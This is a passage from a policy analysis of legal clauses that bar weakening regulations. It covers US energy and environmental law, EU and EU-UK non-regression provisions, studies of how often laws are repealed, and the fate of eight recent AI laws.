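| Clean Air Act, section 193 | Emission cuts in the same pollutant | Controls from before November 15, 1990 | States and EPA |
| Clean Air Act, section 172(e) | Strictness of controls | Controls in force before the air standard changed | EPA |
| Clean Water Act, section 402(o) | Limits on each discharge | The previous permit | EPA or an authorized state |
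| 42 U.S.C. 6295(o)(1) | Energy use or efficiency | The latest published standard, under *Abraham* | Energy secretary |

A measurable quantity helps most in enforcing these clauses. Judges could see that a standard of 12 was weaker than one of 13 without understanding compressors. Congress gave no single number in section 172(e), and EPA and its opponents litigated for more than a decade over which measures the clause protects.

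A fixed baseline date, such as November 15, 1990, leaves little room for dispute but protects only older rules, much as the Collins Amendment's 2010 floor leaves out later increases in bank capital. A baseline that moves with each new permit or standard also protects later gains, but somebody has to decide when a new standard starts to count, as in *Abraham*.

Each clause also names an official whose decision a court can review. Anyone harmed by an appliance rule can petition an appeals court within 60 days, and a separate provision lets citizens sue when the department misses a deadline. Weaker appliance standards raise people's electricity bills, so states and consumer groups have a reason to sue and can show an injury. Opponents of weaker bank capital rules have a harder time showing one.

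### Ways around the clauses

Officials who cannot weaken a standard can sometimes change what it covers. In 2019 the Energy Department withdrew a broader definition of the light bulbs its standards cover before it took effect, then restored the definition in 2022 under President Biden. In 2020 the department created a class for dishwashers that finish a normal cycle within an hour and set no standard for it. The department later abolished the class, but in 2024 the Fifth Circuit found that decision arbitrary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Energy Efficiency Standards Program* (2025).

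The scope of a whole law can shrink in the same way. In 2023 the Supreme Court narrowed the range of waters that the Clean Water Act covers. Section 402(o) requires a comparison between a new permit and the previous one, so it doesn't protect wetlands where companies can now discharge without a permit.

Officials can also avoid the clause by delaying publication. Under *Abraham*, protection begins when a standard is published, so officials who dislike a finished standard have a reason not to publish it. The department completed four rules in 2016 but did not publish them until January 2020, after a federal court ordered it to, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (2026). The clause also does not help when officials fail to raise a standard. In 2021 the department reported 33 late rulemakings, roughly half of its inventory.

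Congress has avoided an open repeal by blocking enforcement. Starting in late 2011, its annual spending bills barred the Department of Energy from enforcing its light bulb standards, which remained law.

Congress can also override the clause. In May 2025 it used disapproval resolutions to cancel stricter standards for gas-fired instantaneous water heaters, walk-in coolers and freezers, and commercial refrigerators. The department had adopted all three in the last weeks of Biden's term, and the clause barred it from weakening them once they were published. The bar on reissuing canceled rules now covers all three.

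### The appliance dispute of 2025 and 2026

On May 12, 2025, the Energy Department announced plans to eliminate or reduce 47 regulations. The Congressional Research Service counts 24 of these as actions on water and energy efficiency, including 21 proposed rules. The department would return ovens to the design requirements that Congress set, according to the Federal Register notice. It would also restore the 2007 standards for external power supplies and the 2012 standards for dehumidifiers, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *DOE Proposes Rescission of Conservation Standards for Several Covered Products* (2025).

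The department gives two main arguments that it may do this. It argues that rescinding a standard is not the same as prescribing an amended one, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *DOE Announces New Wave of Energy Efficiency Rollbacks* (2025). It also argues that the anti-backsliding provision protects only the levels Congress wrote into the statute, so the department may undo any increase it made itself.

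*No, DOE, You Can’t Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025), a reply on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, uses the statute's text to reject the second argument. The provision covers products that the department added to the program, for which Congress never set a level. The next paragraph of the statute also uses the word "maximum" for standards that the department writes. Anyone who petitions for an amended standard must also show that it would save significant energy, a requirement that makes little sense if amendments can loosen standards.

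The department's new reading also conflicts with *Abraham*. Congress had set the air-conditioner minimum at 10, so under that reading the department could lawfully have lowered its own standard from 13 to 12. The Second Circuit held that it could not. A 1987 Senate report gives the department some support, since it described the floor as the standards "established by the legislation". But a committee report carries less weight than the statute, and after *Loper Bright* judges will not defer to the department's reading.

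The department's theory would also leave some products with no federal minimum standard. The Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2025) proposed to rescind the standards for battery chargers entirely. Consumers might fare better under that proposal than under a partial rollback, because states can regulate a product once the department removes every federal standard for it. If the department instead restores an older, weaker standard, federal law still preempts the states. The Appliance Standards Awareness Project's *States Can Avert Utility Bill Hikes Federal Efficiency Standards Rollbacks* (2026) explains this and reports that New York, Vermont, Colorado and Hawaii have adopted backstop laws in case federal standards disappear.

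By late August 2026, the Congressional Research Service listed only two of the 24 actions as final. One repealed the definition of a showerhead, and the other dropped a group of gas products from the program. The department had meanwhile opened two other routes:

- In May 2026 it proposed to put expiration dates in some of its regulations, in the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). It first tried to do this without the usual round of comments before adoption, then withdrew that version, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating*. If it applied such dates to appliance standards, a court would have to decide whether letting a standard lapse counts as weakening it.
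- In July it proposed that a new standard must cut a product's energy use by 10% or save 2 quadrillion British thermal units over 30 years. One quadrillion is about 1% of what the US uses in a year. The Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026) presents this as ending such rules for good, but an assistant secretary quoted there describes the proposal as "about the future".

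The anti-backsliding clause does not forbid a minimum energy saving for new standards, because such a threshold does not weaken existing ones. The Congressional Research Service found that an earlier threshold of 0.3 quadrillion British thermal units would have blocked 14 of 26 rulemakings from 2013 to 2017, but those 14 accounted for only 8% of the energy saved.

In February 2026, the House passed H.R. 4626, which would let the secretary revoke existing standards and would end the mandatory review of each standard every six years. The bill went to a Senate committee and will expire on January 3 unless it becomes law first. An earlier version, printed in a 2024 House report, would have treated revoked standards as still "in effect" for preempting state law, so states could not have replaced them with their own.

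Courts have not yet ruled on the department's reading of the clause, but two decisions in 2026 weakened the standards it is supposed to protect. On June 8 the Supreme Court told a lower court to reconsider its approval of rules for furnaces and commercial water heaters, because the Trump administration now says the rules "rest on a legal error" (Farah, *Supreme Court revives gas industry fight over Biden efficiency regs*, 2026). On August 11 the Fifth Circuit rejected standards for stoves and ovens that were due to start in 2028. The states that sued had argued that the department should have taken comments before finalizing the standards (Farah, *Court nixes Biden-era efficiency rule for cooking appliances*, 2026).

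The furnace case points to another way around the clause. The judges in *Abraham* assumed that the original standard was valid. If the government stops defending a standard and a court strikes it down, the department has not weakened it, and the clause no longer has a standard to protect.

### Outdated and costly standards

When the Energy Department reviews a standard, it can keep or tighten it but cannot loosen it. *Free the Appliances* (2025), from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, criticizes this restriction. The department's forecasts can be wrong. In 2016 it estimated that the strictest option for industrial pumps would save 0.38 quadrillion units of energy over 30 years, and in 2021 it cut the estimate to 0.25. A standard that looked worth its cost under the first estimate might not be under the second. Some costs also fall heavily on particular people.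 Gas companies argue that the furnace rules would force owners of some older buildings to rework their chimneys and vents.

Legal Planet replies that the ban gives manufacturers a reason to find cheaper ways to comply, because they cannot lobby the department for a lower standard. Standards also tend to become easier to meet as technology improves, and the department may adopt one only after finding it technologically feasible and economically justified. The total benefits are large. The Appliance Standards Awareness Project's *External Power Supplies Proposed Rollback Comments* puts the water savings alone at 1.7 trillion gallons, about 12% of what public suppliers withdrew in 2015.

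This reply is convincing for a standard whose costs fall over time, but not for one that was a mistake from the start. The Clean Water Act handles mistakes better because it lets officials loosen a permit limit that rested on a technical error. Under *Abraham*, only a timely court challenge or Congress can undo a mistaken appliance standard. A careful official who knows this may set a weaker standard in the first place.

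Not all manufacturers want to reopen the old standards. Walton (2026) reports in *Stakeholders square off over proposed DOE appliance program changes* that in August 2026 manufacturers welcomed a more predictable process for setting new standards but argued that the changes should not "apply retroactively to standards already finalized". A company that has rebuilt a production line to meet a strict standard has little to gain from letting competitors go back to selling cheaper, less efficient machines.

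## European clauses against reducing protection

US anti-backsliding provisions work best when officials can compare two numbers. European non-regression clauses, most of which bind national governments, usually protect something vaguer, such as a country's general level of worker protection. A government can therefore remove a particular protection and still comply.

### Clause 8(3) on fixed-term work

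A fixed-term contract ends on a set date or when a task is finished. In March 1999 European trade unions and employers' organizations signed a framework agreement that sets minimum standards for such contracts. The EU gave it legal force that June through a directive, which each member state must write into national law. One standard requires states to stop employers from keeping people on one fixed-term contract after another, by requiring a good reason for each renewal or by limiting the contracts' total length or the number of renewals. A state with an equivalent measure can keep that instead.

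Some countries already protected workers better than the agreement required. Their governments could have used the directive as an excuse to cut national rules to the EU minimum. Clause 8(3) therefore provides that implementing the agreement "shall not constitute valid grounds for reducing the general level of protection" of workers in this field. EU lawmakers put similar clauses in other employment directives, including the one on temporary agency work, whose clause is reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 9 Minimum requirements* (2008).

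The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interpreted clause 8(3) in a German case, *Werner Mangold v Rüdiger Helm* (2005). Germany restricted fixed-term contracts but exempted workers aged 60 or over. The law that implemented the directive lowered that age to 58, and a second law lowered it to 52 from January 2003 until the end of 2006. Mangold was 56 when Helm, a lawyer, hired him for eight months in 2003. Mangold argued that both reductions in the age breached the clause. The German government replied that it had made up for them with new guarantees, such as a general ban on discrimination and an extension of the restrictions to small businesses. It also called the dispute contrived, because Helm had publicly argued that the German rule was unlawful.

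The judges accepted the case but did not need to weigh the new guarantees against the lower age. They held that "implementation" includes later amendments as well as a country's first implementing law. But the clause does not forbid a government from reducing protection for an unrelated reason, and Germany had lowered the age to encourage employers to hire older people. The cut to 58 was therefore compatible with clause 8(3), even though Germany had made it in the implementing law itself.

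The non-regression clause did not protect Mangold, but he still won under a separate ban on age discrimination. The German rule let employers keep anyone over 52 on temporary contracts until retirement, whether or not they had ever been unemployed. The judges found that this went further than necessary to help older people find work, and told the German court to set the rule aside.

The Court set out a second condition in *Angelidaki* (2009, available on BAILII), a group of Greek cases. According to the Greek court that referred the cases, a 1920 law let judges treat a temporary contract as permanent if the job met a permanent need. When Greece implemented the directive for public employees in 2004, it dropped this remedy except for some existing contracts. It also excluded workers on a first or only contract from the new protections.

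Under *Angelidaki*, a cut breaches clause 8(3) only if it is connected to implementing the agreement and affects the general level of protection. To meet the second condition, the cut must be "on a scale likely to have an effect overall" on the country's law on fixed-term work. A loss that affects a small share of fixed-term workers is not enough, and new protections can offset lost ones. Greece had adopted all three of the agreement's methods of limiting repeated contracts, and the Court thought these could make up for the lost remedy if they were new to Greek law. It left the final comparison to the Greek court.

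The Court also held that workers cannot use clause 8(3) by itself to have a conflicting national law set aside. A national court must interpret the law in line with the clause as far as possible, but if the law's wording clearly rules that out, the law still applies.

Suppose a country makes every temporary job permanent after two years. It then raises the limit to four years for companies with fewer than ten employees, which employ 5% of its temporary workers.

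- If the government wants small companies to hire more people, the cut has nothing to do with implementing the agreement, and the clause does not apply.
- If the government is revising its implementing law, the clause may apply, but the cut probably affects too few workers to breach it.
- If the government raises the limit to four years for everyone, it might still comply by limiting the number of renewals for the first time.

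In all three cases, someone who would have had a permanent job in the third year may no longer have one. The country must still meet the agreement's minimum standards, but those may be well below what its workers had before.

A good argument for this reading is that the EU had agreed on minimum standards for fixed-term work but had not taken over national employment policy, so a strict clause would have frozen every more generous national rule. But the purpose test would make a similar clause nearly useless for AI safety, because governments that weaken AI rules usually have some other aim. EU lawmakers delayed the AI Act's main duties to avoid higher compliance costs, and Colorado's governor wanted to protect innovation. Article 2(13) of the AI Act is stricter because it applies whatever the Commission's reason.

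### The EU-UK trade agreement

When the UK left the EU, EU governments worried that it would lower its standards to undercut European companies. The Trade and Cooperation Agreement, which has applied since January 2021, therefore contains two non-regression articles, both reproduced by the law firm Travers Smith. In Article 387, each side promises not to "weaken or reduce" its labor and social protection "in a manner affecting trade or investment". In Article 391, each side makes the same promise for the environment and climate.

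These articles are stronger than clause 8(3) because a government cannot avoid them by citing a different purpose, and because they also cover failure to enforce existing rules effectively. Most of the other clauses discussed so far do not cover non-enforcement.

*What does the UK-EU deal mean for workers' rights?*, an analysis by the British think tank IPPR, gives the baseline as the level of protection on December 31, 2020. Like the fixed dates in US law, this baseline does not cover later improvements. In October 2026 the UK government postponed until March 2027 new limits on "fire and rehire", in which an employer dismisses staff and takes them back on worse terms. Those limits did not exist in 2020, so the delay does not take protection below the baseline.

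#### The trade condition

The words about trade may exclude more cases than the baseline does. A panel interpreted similar wording when the US complained, under a Central American trade agreement, that Guatemala had not enforced court orders protecting workers. The panel wanted evidence that particular companies traded with the other countries, or competed with imports from them, and had gained a competitive advantage from the weak enforcement. The US proved this for only one clothing manufacturer. It showed that other companies had avoided paying wages they owed, but not how much they had saved.

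Gluer (2025), an Australian government lawyer, argues that the panel demanded too much and that a future EU-UK panel should ask only whether weaker rules change the conditions of competition. Gluer concludes that even under this easier test, the articles are better suited to preventing unfair competition than to keeping social protection high. An AI treaty with the same condition might let a country drop safeguards for software that only its own police use, because no foreign company would lose business.

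#### Enforcement

Workers and environmental groups can complain to the authorities, but only the EU or the UK can start a case under either article. It has four steps:

1. The side that objects asks for consultations.
2. If they fail, it can ask for a panel of three experts. Each side picks one, and the chair must come from outside the UK and the EU.
3. The panel reports on whether the measure breaches the agreement. The losing side can choose a different remedy from the one the panel recommends, but it still has to comply.
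4. If it does not comply, the other side can eventually suspend some of its own obligations, for example by imposing tariffs, up to the level of the harm.

Some earlier EU trade agreements lacked the last step, so a country could ignore a panel without penalty. But the two sides were slow to prepare for a case. They should have agreed on a list of at least 15 experts in 2021 but still had none in March 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation/Documents* (2026). That July, the UK government added a committee decision, probably the one establishing the list, to its page on the joint committee responsible, *Trade Specialised Committee on Level Playing Field for Open and Fair Competition* (2026).

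Article 411 offers a faster route. Either side can take "rebalancing" measures if it has reliable evidence that a large divergence in standards is materially harming trade. It must first consult the other side and, if that side asks for arbitration, wait for a tribunal, which has 30 days to rule. The divergence can result from one side raising its standards, so the EU could in principle act against the UK even if the UK had not changed its own. Neither side had used Article 411 or the non-regression articles when Gluer wrote in October 2025.

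### Tests in UK law since 2021

EU officials objected to the UK's Strikes (Minimum Service Levels) Act 2023 under Article 387 at a joint committee meeting on October 4, 2023, according to the official *Minutes*. The act allowed ministers to set minimum levels of service during strikes in areas such as health, transport and education. Employers could then name the staff who had to work. UK officials replied that the act complied with the agreement and did not affect trade or investment. The point about trade and investment would have been a strong defense, because public hospitals and fire services seldom compete with foreign companies. Parliament repealed the act through the Employment Rights Act 2025 before any panel considered it.

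Environmental law may provide a better test. The UK's Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 replaces some of developers' environmental obligations with a levy that pays for nature restoration. The European Commission says it is monitoring the act for a possible breach of the non-regression articles (*Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*, 2026). If a housing project destroys a pond, the developer might pay the levy, and the money might be used to restore a pond elsewhere. Whether this protects nature equally well depends on what the restoration achieves, which may take years to find out. The EU would also have to show an effect on trade or investment, which would be hard for housing.

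The European Commission is also watching the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025, which gives ministers broad powers to rewrite product safety rules. Neither non-regression article covers product safety as a separate subject, so a weaker product rule would breach them only if it also reduced protection for workers or the environment. This limits the articles' relevance to most AI safety rules.

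The EU did take the UK to arbitration in October 2024, but under the agreement's fishing provisions and over a rule that increased environmental protection. The UK had banned fishing for sandeels, small fish that many seabirds eat. In April 2025 the tribunal found that the UK had not properly considered whether its ban in English waters was proportionate. The UK revised its assessment and again decided to close those waters, and the Commission did not challenge that decision. The EU had a reason to sue and a clear harm to show because European fishing fleets had lost a specific right. A trading partner is unlikely to have either when a government weakens a rule that mainly protects its own citizens.

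An equivalence test can have more force, as in data protection. The EU lets companies send personal data freely to the UK only while the Commission considers UK protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. When the UK changed its data law in June 2025, the Commission extended its existing approvals by six months and reviewed the changes. It found UK protection still sufficient and renewed the approvals in December, but they will expire on December 27, 2031 unless it extends them. The EU can let them expire without proving that weaker UK rules harmed trade, so the UK has a continuing reason to keep its rules close to the EU's.

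### Judicial independence: a clause in higher law

The Court of Justice recognized a much stronger ban in *Repubblika* (2021). Repubblika, a Maltese civil society group, argued that Malta's prime minister had too much power over the appointment of judges. The Court held that countries join the EU on condition that they respect its founding values, including the rule of law. After joining, they may not change their laws in a way that reduces protection of the rule of law, and so may not adopt rules that undermine judges' independence. Malta won because a 2016 reform had added a committee to assess candidates, which strengthened judges' independence compared with the rules in force when it joined in 2004. Three months later, the Court relied on the same principle in a ruling against Poland's disciplinary system for judges.

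A government cannot escape this ban by showing that it had another policy aim, as Germany did in *Mangold*. A national parliament cannot repeal it either, because the Court based it on the EU treaties, which the member states can change only unanimously. This is a form of entrenchment, which means making a law harder to repeal than an ordinary one.

The ban is hard to copy for AI safety because it rests on the EU treaties. They name the rule of law as a founding value but do not mention AI, so member states would probably have to amend them to give AI rules similar protection. The ban in *Repubblika* applies to member states, so it would not have prevented the European Parliament and the Council from delaying the AI Act.

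### A limit on replacing rules with stricter ones

UK lawmakers took nearly the opposite approach after Brexit. The country had kept many EU rules as domestic law, and section 14 of the *Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Act 2023* let ministers revoke those in secondary legislation (mostly regulations). They could replace a rule with one that had similar objectives or with something quite different, or not replace it at all. But they could act only if they considered that their changes in a subject area, taken together, did "not increase the regulatory burden".

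The act defines a burden broadly, to include financial costs, administrative inconvenience, penalties for businesses, and obstacles to trade, innovation, efficiency or profit. The definition does not subtract the harm that a rule prevents. If ministers had replaced a rule requiring manufacturers to test a product for one hazard with a rule requiring tests for two, they would have had to remove a similar burden elsewhere in the same subject area, however many injuries the second test prevented. A voluntary scheme did not count as a burden, so ministers could always add one.

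The UK limit and the test in *Angelidaki* both allow gains to offset losses, but the UK limit protected businesses from extra costs, while clause 8(3) protects workers from losing rights. The UK limit was also easier to satisfy than it looks, because ministers judged the burden themselves and the act did not require anyone outside government to confirm their judgment.

The act let ministers make regulations under section 14 through June 23, 2026. When they used the section to rewrite labor or environmental rules, they had to stay below this ceiling and above the minimum in the trade agreement. The ceiling never applied to Parliament, which could increase burdens through an ordinary act and did so with the Employment Rights Act 2025.

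## How often rules are undone, and under what conditions

Colorado's AI Act and the FCC's broadband privacy rules are well known partly because lawmakers undid them. A rule that stays in force for thirty years attracts less notice, so a list of famous rollbacks cannot show how common rollback is. To measure that, researchers have to start with a full set of laws and count how many were later weakened or repealed.

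US political scientists have studied how often major laws, federal programs, agencies and executive orders are undone. Most survive for years, and the risk is generally highest in the first decade. The AI laws passed since 2023 have changed faster, but there are very few of them.

### Repeal of major US laws

Jordan Ragusa, a political scientist at the College of Charleston, tracked the landmark laws Congress has passed since the 1950s. He used survival analysis, a method epidemiologists use to study how long patients live, which can include laws that are still on the books. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Handicapping GOP prospects of repealing Obamacare in the 114th Congress*, Ragusa reports that the risk of repeal rose for about ten years after a law passed, peaked in the fifth Congress, and then fell, reaching 4% after about forty years. Repeal in this research usually means the loss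 of some provisions, because Congress rarely repeals a whole law.

No government publication lists repeals, so Ragusa and Birkhead compiled a list from old newspapers and reference books for *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (2015). They found 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or 1.3 per two-year Congress. Their 2020 book, *Congress in Reverse*, reports 111 over the same years, according to Washington Monthly's *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020). The total evidently depends heavily on which repeals count as major.

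LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation* (2015) explains repeals mainly in terms of parties. Repeals are most likely when the majority party is ideologically united and has just returned from a long time in the minority. Republicans met both conditions in 1995, when the model estimates that a one-standard-deviation rise in party unity more than tripled the probability of repeal. Tax laws and wartime laws were also unusually likely to be repealed.

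Repeal is still hard. Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* reports that over a 60-year period, repeal bills were less likely to pass either chamber than new laws, amendments, reauthorizations or spending bills. Lawmakers can trade provisions for votes when they write a new law, but a plain repeal can only be accepted or rejected. That may be why opponents of AI rules have mostly replaced, narrowed or postponed them, which leaves something to bargain over.

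Ragusa's explanations for the ten-year rise are hard to reconcile. In the Monitor he attributed it to flaws that appear once a law is operating. In *Undoing Past Policies* he finds little evidence that lawmakers repeal laws to fix their flaws, and calls such claims "cheap talk". The rise may reflect how long a law's opponents have to wait before they control Congress.

In early 2025 Ragusa thought that two of Biden's main laws, on semiconductor subsidies and clean energy, had a good chance of surviving the new Republican Congress. Companies in Republican districts were receiving the money, and 18 House Republicans had asked their leader not to repeal the energy tax credits prematurely. The semiconductor law survived, but in July 2025 Congress ended the tax credit for electric cars and set early deadlines for the wind and solar credits. Organized beneficiaries therefore gave the energy law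 less protection than he expected.

### Amendments, programs and agencies

Most changes to AI laws have been amendments. Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied amendments to significant acts of Congress in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*. They found that laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than those written by strong, unified ones. Disagreement between the House and Senate at passage also made later amendment more likely. They counted any major change to the original bargain, including changes that strengthened a law, so their study doesn't measure rollback directly.

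This result seems to contradict Ragusa and Birkhead, who found that laws passed by one party were more likely to be repealed than laws with mixed support. Both results could be right. Members of a mixed coalition want different things and may keep adjusting their compromise, while a one-party law stays unchanged until the other party wins and tries to repeal it.

Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) examined federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003. The political scientist Eric Patashnik, summarizing their result in an interview with the Niskanen Center, said that a program has a 4% to 5% chance of ending or changing substantially in each of its first ten years. At that rate, 8% to 10% of programs would end or change substantially within two years, and 34% to 40% within ten.

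In *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), Carpenter and Lewis found that US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 faced the highest risk of termination five years after they were created. The risk was lower when different parties controlled Congress and the White House. The US AI Safety Institute changed its name and mission after nineteen months, though the study would not count that as a termination.

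### Executive orders

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, applied survival analysis to executive orders from 1937 to 2013. She concluded that how long an order lasts depends on its own features and on the later political climate.

Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, corrected an earlier dataset and extended it to 2021. They count about 1,600 revocations among roughly 6,500 executive orders, or about a quarter. President Reagan revoked more than 360 of these with one order in 1986, and the White House called them all obsolete or inactive. Without them, the share falls to about a fifth. They also found that the results could change direction depending on which control variables they included. The most stable finding was that presidents revoke orders from predecessors they disagree with.

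In one analysis, presidents revoked about 11% of orders during the next full presidential term, and a change of party raised the chance by about 4.5 percentage points. Biden's AI order was therefore in the minority, even among orders inherited by the other party. But the transition in 2025 was unusual. On his first day back, Trump revoked dozens of orders at once, including the AI order. By comparison, *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on the durability of executive orders, reports that George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's.

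### Patashnik's account of lasting reform

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) covers reforms that spread their benefits thinly across the public and impose costs on organized groups. Most AI safety rules do the same. A developer knows what a safety test costs, but the people it protects don't know that it spared them a disaster.

In his account, such a reform lasts if it changes who has power and what they have invested. When Congress deregulated US airlines in 1978, it also arranged to abolish the board that had set fares and routes. New airlines entered, old ones rebuilt their networks, and soon no agency was left that could restore the old system. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but left the same congressional committees in charge and the same industries asking them for favors. Congress gradually restored many of the breaks.

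Beneficiaries can also turn against a reform. In 1988 Congress extended Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans, to cover catastrophic illness, and made older people pay for it. Many of them were furious about the cost, and Congress repealed the main provisions the next year. Econlib's *The 1989 Repeal of an Entitlement* points out that this case does not meet all of Ragusa's conditions, because the same party controlled Congress throughout.

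Patashnik argues in Washington Monthly that people should feel a law's benefits before its opponents get a chance to repeal it, and that the law should divide the opposition if possible. Limits on methane leaks, for example, cost some oil and gas companies much less than others, so the cleaner companies might defend them. Frontier AI laws could divide developers in the same way if they required safety tests that some developers already run, although those developers might still prefer no law.

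### Eight AI laws

The table lists one statute from each of eight jurisdictions. To qualify, a law must have been enacted between 2023 and 2025 and must place binding duties or prohibitions on private companies because of risks from AI. Where a jurisdiction has several qualifying laws, the table lists the one with the broadest duties. It leaves out executive orders, agency rules, and laws on a single product or type of content, such as deepfakes. The 2025 cutoff excludes SB 315, the Illinois frontier AI measure.

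| Law | Enacted | Main duties apply | First weakening | At 12 months | At 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, SB 149 | March 2024 | May 2024 | March 2025, narrowed | Intact | Narrowed |
| Colorado, SB 24-205 | May 2024 | Never enforced | August 2025, postponed | Intact | Repealed and replaced |
| EU AI Act | August 2024 (entry into force) | In stages, 2025 to 2028 | July 2026, postponed and narrowed | Intact | Postponed and narrowed |
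| Illinois, HB 3773 | August 2024 | January 2026 | None known | Intact | Intact |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | January 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026, fines suspended | Text intact, no fines | Too young |
| Texas, HB 149 | June 2025 | January 2026 | None known | Intact | Too young |
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | None known | Intact | Too young |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | March 2026, narrowed and postponed | Already narrowed | Too young |

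Lawmakers have repealed only one of the eight laws, and they replaced it. They narrowed three (Utah, the EU and New York) and postponed three (Colorado, the EU and New York), and South Korea's government suspended fines. Some laws appear in more than one of these groups. Three laws have survived with no known weakening.

Seven of the eight laws were unchanged after one year, but of the four that are two years old, only the Illinois law is still unchanged. Three of four is far more than the 8% to 10% expected for federal programs. If each law had a 10% chance of being weakened within two years, the chance of at least three of the four being weakened would be less than 0.5%. Still, a narrowed disclosure duty may be a smaller change than those Berry, Burden and Howell counted.

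Four laws are also too few to estimate a rate. A standard 95% confidence interval for a rate of three in four is 19% to 99%. The result depends on the starting date chosen for the EU act, which was still intact 24 months after the presidents of Parliament and the Council signed it on June 13, 2024.

The choice of laws also affects the results. These eight drew unusual attention from companies and journalists, and the table omits AI laws passed in other countries, such as Vietnam. California postponed a separate law on labeling AI-generated content from January to August 2026, which would be a fourth postponement if the table included it. Including binding executive measures would add Biden's order and the AI Diffusion Rule.

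**Utah** required businesses to tell customers who asked that they were dealing with generative AI, and required licensed professionals to disclose it without being asked. In 2025 legislators limited the professionals' duty to high-risk interactions, such as those involving medical or financial advice. They also extended the law, which was due to expire in May 2025, to July 2027.

**Illinois** forbids employers to use AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and requires them to tell workers when they use it for decisions such as hiring. This law and Colorado's both date from 2024, covered unintended discrimination, and gave companies at least sixteen months to prepare. But Illinois added a few paragraphs to its Human Rights Act, which an existing agency enforces, and did not require risk programs or yearly assessments, so employers had less new paperwork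 to object to.

South Korea's AI law covers "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care and hiring, requires labels on AI-generated content, and adds safety duties for the largest models. The law took effect on schedule, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Because the maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), the suspension may matter less to large companies than the public duty to comply.

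**Texas** bans developing or using AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. The law's survival so far is weak evidence that it will last, because the legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years and has not held one since passing the law. The next begins in January 2027.

Texas legislators also started with a much broader bill that resembled Colorado's, and California's governor vetoed a stricter bill before signing SB 53. So two of the three surviving laws were weakened before they passed. Counting only what happens after enactment makes such laws look more successful than they are, because opponents had already won much of what they wanted.

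### Which conditions go with rollback

The next table tests seven possible causes against the AI laws and the older cases in banking, broadband and energy.

| Condition | Cases that fit | Cases that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak legal form | Biden's AI order; the 2024 White House memo on agencies' AI | Colorado, New York and the EU weakened statutes within two years |
| Long gap before application | Colorado; the EU's high-risk duties; the swaps push-out rule | Illinois kept its law through a 17-month gap; Utah narrowed a law that had started within two months |
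| Change of government | Biden's AI order; broadband privacy; net neutrality in 2017 | Colorado, New York and Utah had the same governors; South Korea's law outlasted a change of president |
| Concentrated costs, no organized beneficiaries | The swaps push-out rule; broadband privacy; Colorado | California's SB 53 and the core of the Collins Amendment survive |
| Missing standards | The EU's high-risk duties | The EU's duties for general-purpose models started on time although their code of practice was late; Biden's order fell for other reasons |
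| Pressure from a higher level of government | Colorado, after the Justice Department joined the lawsuit | California kept SB 53 under similar pressure; the EU has no government above it |
| No recent, visible harm | Congress's 2018 cuts to bank rules, ten years after the crisis | Regulators proposed lower bank capital in 2026, three years after Silicon Valley Bank failed; SB 53 survives without a comparable AI disaster |

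None of these conditions is enough on its own. Concentrated costs explain why companies lobby, but not why Colorado's act was undone and California's was not, because both laws imposed costs on companies to protect a largely unorganized public. Glass-Steagall supports this explanation better, because securities firms had a motive to defend it.

A change of government explains the federal executive and FCC cases well, but not the AI statutes. Ragusa and Birkhead's model describes a party that returns to power and removes its rival's laws, but in Colorado and New York the politicians who passed the laws also weakened them. Both governors had wanted changes when they signed. A governor's reservations at signing may be a better warning sign for state AI laws than the next election, although two cases cannot establish that.

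Visible harm seems to help governments add new rules more than it helps them keep old ones. When new cyber dangers appeared, Trump added a voluntary testing scheme but did not restore Biden's reporting requirement. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, regulators proposed a stricter rule on securities losses but also proposed lowering capital requirements overall.

The AI statutes give the most support to the long gap, and health policy shows a similar pattern. Scheffler (2024) shows that Congress and the courts removed or cut back several major parts of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, including some that never took effect. One was a tax on expensive employer health plans, due to start in 2018. Congress postponed it to 2020, then to 2022, and repealed it in December 2019 before anyone had paid it. That history is a reason to treat a postponement as a possible first step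 toward repeal, as it was in Colorado.

However, these laws may be vulnerable because their duties are demanding, rather than because of the gap between enactment and application. Lawmakers usually allow more time for duties that are harder to meet. The EU gave companies six months to stop banned practices but two years to prepare for the high-risk duties, and Utah's simple disclosure rule started within two months. Demanding duties also give companies more reason to lobby, so they might have been weakened even with an early start date. Illinois is the best evidence against blaming the gap alone, because its law had a long gap but added relatively little paperwork. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a demanding AI law that applied soon after enactment, and none of the eight laws did.

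## Writing an equal-replacement clause for an AI safety law

A later legislature can repeal an equal-replacement clause, so the clause mainly restrains officials. This limit matters more for AI than it did for air conditioners, because legislatures have made most of the cuts to AI statutes since 2025.

### Why the later law wins

When two statutes conflict and courts cannot reconcile them, the later one applies. Vermeule and Posner give the example of an Ohio law that "permanently established" the town of Canfield as its county's seat. A later legislature moved the seat, and in *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879) the U.S. Supreme Court held that the earlier law could not prevent this.

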